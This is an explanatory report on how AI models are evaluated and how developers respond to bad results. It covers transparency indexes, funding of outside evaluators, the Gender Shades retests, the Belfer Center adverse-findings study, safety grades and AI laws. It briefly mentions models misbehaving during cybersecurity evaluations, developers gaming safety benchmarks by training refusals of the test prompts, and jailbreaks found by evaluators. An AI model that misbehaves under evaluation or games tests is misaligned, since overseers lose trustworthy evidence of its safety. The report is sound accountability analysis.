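Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on ability and 5 of 63 on safety and responsibility. But the second set of tests is mixed. It includes HarmBench, BBQ, which dates from 2021, and SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. A developer may have good reasons to skip an old test and run a harder one of its own. Stanford HAI similarly notes that developers test for safety internally but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It also notes that the independent websites that rank models have concentrated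 on ability. That began to change this month, when Artificial Analysis launched its safety index.

Some newer system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, show what a developer may report instead. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from five tests of hacking ability, including ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench, and from further tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the five is on Stanford HAI's list. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also cites outside testing by METR, which agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's engineers at AI research.

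In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. No benchmark table would show this change, and a reader learns more from it than from another HarmBench score. However, Anthropic selects the tests and summarises the outsiders' findings in its own words. It also reported the most safety benchmarks of the seven developers in the table, so its cards are a poor guide to what the others disclose.

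Even a published score may be impossible to check. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, an online catalogue of AI test results, shows that 78% of results leave out at least one relevant detail of how the tester ran the model. The most common omissions are the maximum answer length and the settings that control how the model generates text. Without these details, an outsider who gets a different score cannot tell whether the developer made a mistake or used other settings.

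### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have graded how much developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the latest results, which cover 13 companies. A foundation model is a large model that people can use to build many products.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 questions about its main model, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions cover what went into building the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. For example, a company gets a point if it evaluates the model's risks before release and publishes the results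 when the model comes out.

Two team members independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to make its first response to its provisional score. Companies corrected or added to about 19 answers on average, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. A company too busy to reply will therefore look more secretive than it is, though it could have avoided this by publishing the information beforehand.

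In 2023 the average score was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12. In 2024 the average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85. In 2025 the average fell to 41, although IBM set a record with 95. xAI and Midjourney, which makes images, tied for last place with 14 each.

Stanford HAI announced these results under the title *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. That overstates the evidence, because Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the 100 questions and changed another 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last stage of development.

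The group of companies also changed. Four of the 13 in 2025 were new, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, a fall of 9 points instead of 17. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team contacted sent in a report about themselves, but only 7 of 23 did in 2025. The team compiled the other six 2025 reports itself from public sources, with help from an AI agent.

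The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because that was the first year companies could earn points for new information they included in a report to the index team. However, there is some direct evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Comparisons within a single year are more reliable, and the 2025 answers about testing support Stanford HAI's table.

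| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the tests | 0 |

The four companies that published risk tests were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to incentives, because good results on ability tests help sell a model, while published risks can help an injured customer sue. If they are right, voluntary disclosure will tend to leave out the information a forum needs to question a developer.

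Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but see little benefit in reaching the top. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did better and took the first three places, possibly because a business customer can demand documents before signing a contract, while someone using a free chatbot cannot.

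The index gives a company the same point whether the risk test results it publishes are alarming or reassuring. It makes sense to reward candour in this way, but a high score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. The pharmacy should not choose IBM's model because of the company's score of 95. It could use the index to find out which developers publish information it can review.

### Who runs the tests and who funds the outsiders

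*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines the 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards released with leading models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

System cards are a better guide than EvalEval's catalogue to the evidence that developers rely on when they release a model. The catalogue seems to contradict them, since third parties produced 92% of its roughly 135,000 scores. But an outsider can run one public benchmark on hundreds of models and add hundreds of scores to the catalogue, most of which no developer will ever cite. A simple count of the tests in system cards still gives a five-minute quiz the same weight as a month of expert testing.

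The money for outside evaluation comes from a small set of charitable, corporate and government funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that this funding is significantly more concentrated than a random allocation would be. If one funder loses interest, several evaluators may lose their income at once. The paper could map only the relationships that funders and evaluators disclose, so it may have missed some ties to developers.

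Some evaluators disclose their funders and clients. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* names the charities and individuals who support it, often with the amounts. It also lists work for Google DeepMind that included evaluating a mathematical AI system on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. The page may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can at least take the connection to Google DeepMind into account, which they couldn't do if Epoch AI published only a score.

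### A common fund for evaluators

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, policy researchers Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a way to separate evaluators from the companies that pay them. Their model is the German inspection associations known as TÜV. The first grew out of a group that more than 20 business owners formed after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. As a warning, they cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

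Under the plan, each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate the payments as follows:

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The lower and upper figures reflect the range of capital spending among top companies. These budgets can include more than AI, so the real payments might be smaller. Koivula and Tlaie note that large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts.

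An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract or drop a strict one. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and after a set period they would have to hand over each company's evaluations to another evaluator.

A smaller common fund already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supports research through its AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, or roughly half a million dollars each on average. This shows that competitors can pay into a shared fund, but giving grants to researchers is much less threatening to them than letting an outside party choose who will inspect their next model.

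Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competition authorities may object when rivals pool their money, which is one reason to have an independent nonprofit in charge. They also note that many qualified evaluators used to work for AI companies, and some still own shares that they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later. A common fund does not remove these conflicts of interest, so they also propose professional rules.

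Rotating evaluators would be hard at present because there are so few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field of a few specialised private groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. Many of the private groups concentrate on particular risks. If only two groups can competently test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a developer will soon have to return to the first. Steady funding might encourage new groups to form, but they would need several years to build expertise.

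Access is a more serious problem. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations of leading models have not included access to the developer's live internal systems. Without that access, evaluators struggle to judge whether the company's internal safeguards are good enough. Even an evaluator with a secure income needs the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes the last report can refuse. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have sufficient access, but the fund itself cannot force a company to grant it.

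The fund would also depend on voluntary payments. A developer that expects bad results could refuse to join, and a member could threaten to leave. A legal duty to pay would solve this, but it would then amount to a tax, and people would reasonably ask why the government should not choose the evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four ways to create the tests: governments do it themselves, hire contractors, give grants to outsiders or leave it to the developers. It proposes criteria for choosing between them case by case. For instance, a government might itself create tests that involve secret knowledge of weapons and give grants for tests of medical advice.

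*The AI Eval Political Economy*, by Leicht, argues that developers decide which outside findings to publicise and have used mildly frightening ones to their own advantage. The more evaluations look like company PR, the less support they will have as policy tools. An industry fund would not fully remove that suspicion, because the money would still come from the developers.

The Frontier Model Forum favours outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", as a complement to internal safety work. Koivula and Tlaie want the forum to provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. If it does, the fund's usefulness will depend heavily on who decides which contexts are appropriate. The fund would still improve on private contracts, because no single developer could choose its own examiner. It would do the most good alongside a rule that guarantees access.

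### What deployers say they do

Businesses that use AI could pressure developers by refusing to buy unsafe models. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025, in many regions but not in China. The share of respondents whose organisations had no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. The average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a scale of 1 to 4, so a typical organisation was still working its policies into everyday practice.

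Respondents became less satisfied with how their organisations handled AI incidents. In both years, 8% said their organisation had experienced one. Within this group, the share rating the response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, and the share rating it as good fell from 39% to 24%. The change may partly reflect higher standards, and it concerns a small fraction of the sample. All the answers are self-assessments by people who have reason to present their employers as responsible.

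The survey is most useful for what it reveals about the risks that deployers care about.

| Risk | Consider it relevant (2025) | Actively work to reduce it (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Deployers worry mainly that the system will be wrong, which AILuminate does not test, and many of the hazards that AILuminate does cover matter little to a company that wants help with invoices. Demand for safety grades may therefore be low among deployers because the grades don't measure what concerns them, rather than because deployers are careless. The 15-point gap for unintended actions is more worrying, given the damage that agents can do.

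Respondents most often blamed slow progress on a lack of knowledge and training (59%), followed by a lack of money or staff (48%). Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. A large hospital group can hire people to test a chatbot before patients use it. A small online pharmacy will probably have to rely on results published by the developer and a few outsiders, and it may have no staff who can tell which results apply to its own product.

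## Follow-up studies: do developers change after a bad result?

The pharmacy can use a published test result to avoid a dangerous model, but everyone else who uses the model still faces the fault until the developer repairs it. To find out whether developers make repairs, some researchers have retested the same products, and others have searched the public record for a company's response. Retests give better evidence but take more work. The clearest early case comes from facial analysis, years before chatbots were widely used.

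### Gender Shades and the retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They were sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one existing set of test photos and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set. It contained photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose official portraits were free to use. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

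The worst of the three products misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. None of them misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

In December 2017, the three companies received the paper with all company names removed, along with the date the results would be released. The names appeared in February 2018, when the *New York Times* covered the study. Security researchers disclose software flaws in much the same way, so that a company has time to prepare a fix but cannot keep the problem secret. One of the testers, Gebru, worked at Microsoft's research arm, but the paper reported Microsoft's errors along with those of the other companies.

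*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products on the same faces in August 2018. It also tested two products that Gender Shades had left out, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small company. In the table, the "gap" is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
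|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions by the time of the retest. IBM took 66 days and the other two took about 190. The changes in accuracy are much too large to be due to chance. Even IBM, which improved least for darker-skinned women, misclassified about 48 fewer of the roughly 270 in the photos than before.

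It is harder to show that the publicity caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the study at least affected what they worked on. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group the study had drawn attention to, but this is weaker evidence because the products already made hardly any mistakes on lighter-skinned men and so had little room to improve there.

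The table's comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't be used to estimate the effect of naming a company, because nobody tested those two in 2017. A researcher would need to subtract the improvement among unnamed companies from the improvement among named ones. If Amazon's overall error had been 16.4% in 2017, it would have improved exactly as much as IBM without being named. The two companies also weren't neutral choices. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because police were using its product. The retest therefore shows that companies can fix an embarrassing fault within months of its discovery, but it is weaker evidence that they did so because they were named.

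The improvements were also more limited than the companies' announcements might have suggested. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the photos on which its software was at least 99% confident. Both figures are correct, but IBM's excludes customers whose photos fall below that threshold.

In 2019 NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. A company could therefore have fixed every problem that Gender Shades measured and still sold software that mistook one Black woman for another.

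### 211 adverse findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues searched the public record for their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published in November 2026. Retesting every AI model that has ever had a bad result would have been an enormous job.

Researchers collected evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, then sorted the findings in stages.

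| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these 179, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Of these 179, findings without one | 154 |

The last figure, 86% of the 179, is the study's main result, and it depends heavily on two definitions.

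The study counted a finding as adverse only if it rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to something that may be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. These frameworks state which risks developers test for and what they will do about them. Relying on them is sensible because a developer can hardly dismiss a hazard that the industry has put in writing. But the frameworks mostly concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A report that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of common medicines might not count as adverse, so the study is a poor guide to how developers treat everyday harms.

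A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model will help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. A later announcement that the company has "strengthened its biosecurity protections" would not count, because it is vague and does not mention the report. An announcement that the company has added a filter for questions about growing viruses in response to the report would count, if the filter was proportionate to the risk.

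Deciding what is specific and what is proportionate takes judgment, and people would disagree. At least the criteria for significant risk were fixed in advance, so the researchers could not adjust them after seeing which findings had received a response.

The 154 findings also don't each represent a separate decision to do nothing, because the reports contain about two and a half findings each, and several findings about one model may describe the same weakness. Developers had at most three and a half months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out.

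Governments did little more. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. This is the most direct evidence so far that people with power rarely publicly act on bad results.

### Why silence does not prove inaction

The public record can be misleading. Of the three companies in Gender Shades, Megvii reduced its overall error the most, yet it seemed the least responsive when Raji and Buolamwini looked for statements in English. Under the Belfer Center's rules, it would probably have counted as not responding.

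AI developers have several reasons to repair a fault without announcing it. Describing the repair may help attackers get around it, and admitting that an outsider found a dangerous fault may give someone evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company cannot share all its safety information publicly because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out the details of an attack, but much less convincing grounds for not saying whether a known problem still exists.

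Developers fix some problems before the public hears of them. For example, an evaluator with early access may report a jailbreak, which the developer blocks before releasing the model. The system card may then mention outside testing in a single sentence. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that system cards often refer to outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and that reporting varies even between one developer's own models. A researcher would often find no explicit link between a finding and a mitigation.

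The 25 documented responses are therefore a minimum. If developers quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, they responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%. If they dealt with none, the figure is 14%. The public record doesn't show how many they dealt with. An announcement also doesn't prove that a repair works, as IBM's 3.46% shows, so some of the 25 may have failed.

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. The study does not show that "companies ignore 86% of safety warnings", though newspaper readers may remember it that way.

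The missing record is still a problem for accountability, because a developer that repairs a fault in secret makes its product safer without explaining anything to anyone. The 86% reliably measures how often the public gets no explanation, but not how often a fault remains.

An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by retesting a sample of the 154 findings. It would run the original attacks and some new variants on the developer's current model, then report how many still work. The results would show whether customers are still exposed, but not why a developer made a change. The sample would have to leave out findings about models that the developer has withdrawn.

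### The AI Safety Index

Studies of single findings don't show whether a company is becoming more careful overall. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* since December 2024. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies.

The institute uses public documents and a questionnaire it sends to the companies to gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a grade from A to F in each area. They decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute turns the grades into numbers, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, and averages them. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

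Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results, including those from HELM Safety, and all four fall under current harms. A developer with perfect benchmark scores could still get a poor overall grade if it had no safety framework and no protection for whistleblowers.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
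| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The three leading companies all have better grades than they had in December 2024, and Meta has risen from an F to a D+. Pressure from public grades could explain these improvements, but several other explanations fit just as well.

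Small changes in the table mean very little. A company needs 2.3 points for a C+, and OpenAI fell to a C in 2026 because it missed that cutoff by 0.02. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

The criteria have changed too. The latest edition keeps 35 indicators from the previous one and adds two, on how companies handle serious incidents and on military use of their models. Neither addition is likely to raise any company's grade. The criteria also changed for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025.

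Companies can also raise their grades by cooperating with the institute. The five companies that answered the 2026 questionnaire are the five with the highest grades. Taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the answers give the experts evidence they would not otherwise have, though companies with good practices may also be more willing to describe them. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A developer that disagrees with the statement can fairly object that the institute is grading its opinions.

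The written criticisms are more useful than the letter grades for judging whether the index led to change. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised OpenAI for being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the winter edition, reviewers complained that companies still lacked independent oversight, open analysis of how harm might come about, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. Half a year later, in summer 2026, the companies had not fixed the main faults. Meta's framework had more detail on how harm might come about, but reviewers were still asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for thresholds that outsiders could measure, and they wanted independent audits at Google DeepMind.

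The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Some had made the promise depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic still kept its C+ because it did better than the others in most areas, so a grade averaged across areas can hide the loss of a promise that many people would consider the most important.

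The institute mentions another cause for the improvements companies did make. Five companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company that rewrites its framework to comply with a law will look, six months later, as if it had responded to its grade. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to find a company that adopted a recommendation no law required and gave the index as its reason. So far, most of the changes the grades recorded seem to have had other causes. The institute may still have influenced the laws or the staff who wrote the new frameworks, but researchers can't determine that from the grades.

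### What the companies promise to do

A company's safety framework is supposed to set out in advance what the company will do after a bad result. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the company must bring its safeguards up to a matching level of strength or, if it can't, stop training or releasing the model. An outsider could then compare what the company did with what it had promised.

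In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked whether the frameworks are precise enough for this. They work at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with a quotation from the framework, an explanation and a suggested improvement, so companies can dispute individual scores.

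The scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not listed. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The wording of safety frameworks often leaves companies free to do nothing. In many frameworks, the company promises only that it "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", without making clear who makes the final decision. Several measure a model's danger against what competitors have already released, so if every company lowered its standards a little, none would break its promise. It is very hard to catch a company violating such commitments, whatever its model's benchmark results.

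Stelling and colleagues accept that nuclear power had decades to develop its methods, while AI safety frameworks are only a few years old. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Companies could hire a chief risk officer without any scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

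The scores rate written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework could score lower than a careless company that ignores its good one. The scoring also gives more weight to whether a commitment exists than to whether it would work. Anthropic came first both here, with 34%, and in the AI Safety Index, with a C+, which suggests that the ranking of companies is more reliable than any judgement of how good they are.

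Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will encourage companies to improve by affecting their reputations. They cite research on this but did not test it themselves. Some of the revised frameworks they examined had become weaker without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing out of a promise unless it publishes a list of changes and reasons, which would take almost no effort.

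Legal pressure may help less than expected, because if a law fines a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have good reason to keep the framework vague.

### Did car makers respond to crash tests?

Crash-test ratings are old enough to provide better evidence. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, compared the agency's frontal test results with deaths on the road. When two cars of equal weight collided head-on and both drivers wore seat belts, the driver of the car with the good test result was 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with the poor one. Test results improved steadily between the 1979 and 1991 models, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20% to 25% over the same period.

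So the test measured something real, and cars' scores improved. But cars were also improving for other reasons, including stricter regulations and better engineering, and Kahane had no unrated cars for comparison.

A later episode comes closer to an experiment. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a harder test. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier, as it might hit a tree or a pole. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested were rated Good or Acceptable. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three quarters of those models were rated Good.

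The institute then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had a Good rating for the driver's side, but only one would have earned a Good for the passenger's. Three would have been Acceptable, two Marginal and one Poor.

Both sides of a car have the same manufacturer, model year and legal requirements. General progress in car safety should have protected the passenger as well as the driver, so the test must account for most of the difference between the two sides. Seven vehicles is a small sample, but this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between IBM and Amazon. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated Good, although they were a different class of vehicle from the seven and their makers knew that the new rating was coming.

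Safety ratings changed how manufacturers built cars, and some manufacturers improved only what the ratings measured. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to refuse the test prompts, which costs far less than strengthening a car's structure.

The car ratings also had advantages that AI benchmarks lack. Buyers could see the ratings and had plenty of similar cars to choose from. The insurers who paid for the harder test save money when fewer people are hurt, so they gain from strict ratings, and nobody in AI has quite the same role.

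### Oversight in other industries

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. The researchers conclude that formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Three American agencies provide examples of such arrangements.

When the Food and Drug Administration finds a serious violation at a drug factory, it can send a warning letter, which it publishes. The company normally has 15 working days to explain in writing how it will correct the problem. The agency can later issue a letter closing the case, but only after checking the corrections. Anyone can therefore look up whether a published case is still open, which the Belfer Center researchers could not do for AI.

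The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, is more like a benchmark maker because it cannot order anyone to make changes. But the Secretary of Transportation must by law respond in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. The board publishes the status of each recommendation until it closes it. By its own count, recipients have acted on about four in five.

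Part of the gap between that figure and the Belfer Center's 14% probably comes from how responses were recorded, so it doesn't show that airlines and transport agencies are nearly six times as responsible as AI developers. The board asks each recipient what it has done and records the answer, while the Belfer Center researchers could count only what companies had chosen to announce. AI evaluators could copy the board's method without any new law, by writing to the developer after each adverse finding, setting a deadline, and publishing the reply or reporting that none came.

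The third agency offers a way around the problem of secrecy. Congress created this board after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. If its inspectors criticise a firm's quality control system, the board keeps the criticism secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction by then. The threat of publicity gives firms a reason to fix problems, and inspectors can be frank without publicly embarrassing the firms that do.

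An AI evaluator could handle a dangerous jailbreak in the same way. It would tell the developer privately, retest the model after a fixed period with new variants of the attack, and name the developer if the attack still worked. It would never publish the method. Twelve months would be far too long to wait, since most models are out of date by then. The evaluator would also need to test the developer's next model, because a fault trained out of one version can return in another.

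## Laws, codes and access agreements: what each party must do

AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to assess their most capable models, publish how they manage the risks and report serious incidents to a government office. None of these laws requires a particular benchmark or a minimum score. They also don't require a developer to reply to an outsider's benchmark result by a deadline, whereas a drug factory has a deadline for replying to a warning letter.

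The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, two of the main laws for developers, are in force as of 6 December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The table also includes developers' usage policies because these private contracts bind most deployers and users more directly than any statute.

| Party | Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Heaviest penalty |
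|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU AI Act (in force) | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Developer | California SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| Developer | New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
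| Developer | Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | State Attorney General | Civil penalties |
| Deployer | EU AI Act, high-risk uses (postponed) | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Deployer and user | Developers' usage policies (in force) | Avoid forbidden uses, leave the safeguards alone | The developer | Loss of access |
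| Researcher | US computer-crime law (in force) | Do not enter systems without authorisation | Prosecutors, or the company in a civil suit | Prison or damages |
| US regulators | June 2026 executive order (in effect) | Arrange voluntary access to models before release | The White House | None |

For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty is $300 million in Europe and $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, for a single violation in California.

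### Developers in Europe

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The developer of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it what the model can and cannot do, which lets a pharmacy learn a little more about the technology further up its supply chain. Openly released models are largely exempt, unless they are among the most capable.

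The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but can choose the tests. The Commission may also place a model below the computing threshold in this class, and may consider its scores on capability benchmarks when deciding. A low score on a safety benchmark has no automatic effect under the Act.

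A Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission and completed it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer defines levels of risk in advance, decides which are acceptable, and explains in a report to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risk falls within the acceptable levels. The developer therefore sets the standard and judges whether its own model meets it, though the office can object.

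Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip outside testing only if it shows that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, because so few groups can do this work.

Under the Act, a bad test result can lead to a sanction. A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk, and a company that builds on a model can file a complaint against its developer. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and ask the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses. Nobody has to start this process when a benchmark maker publishes an alarming result, but a well-documented result would give the scientists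 a good reason to warn the AI Office.

### Developers under American state law

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and state how much they used outside evaluators to assess a new model. They may set their own thresholds for danger.

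A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. A developer may therefore release a model that did badly on a safety test covering help with biological weapons, but it may not lie about the result. This rule is useful for accountability because it gives legal weight to claims that companies once made only for publicity.

The three state laws have the same basic structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can prepare much of the paperwork once. Illinois's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours. The limit falls to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

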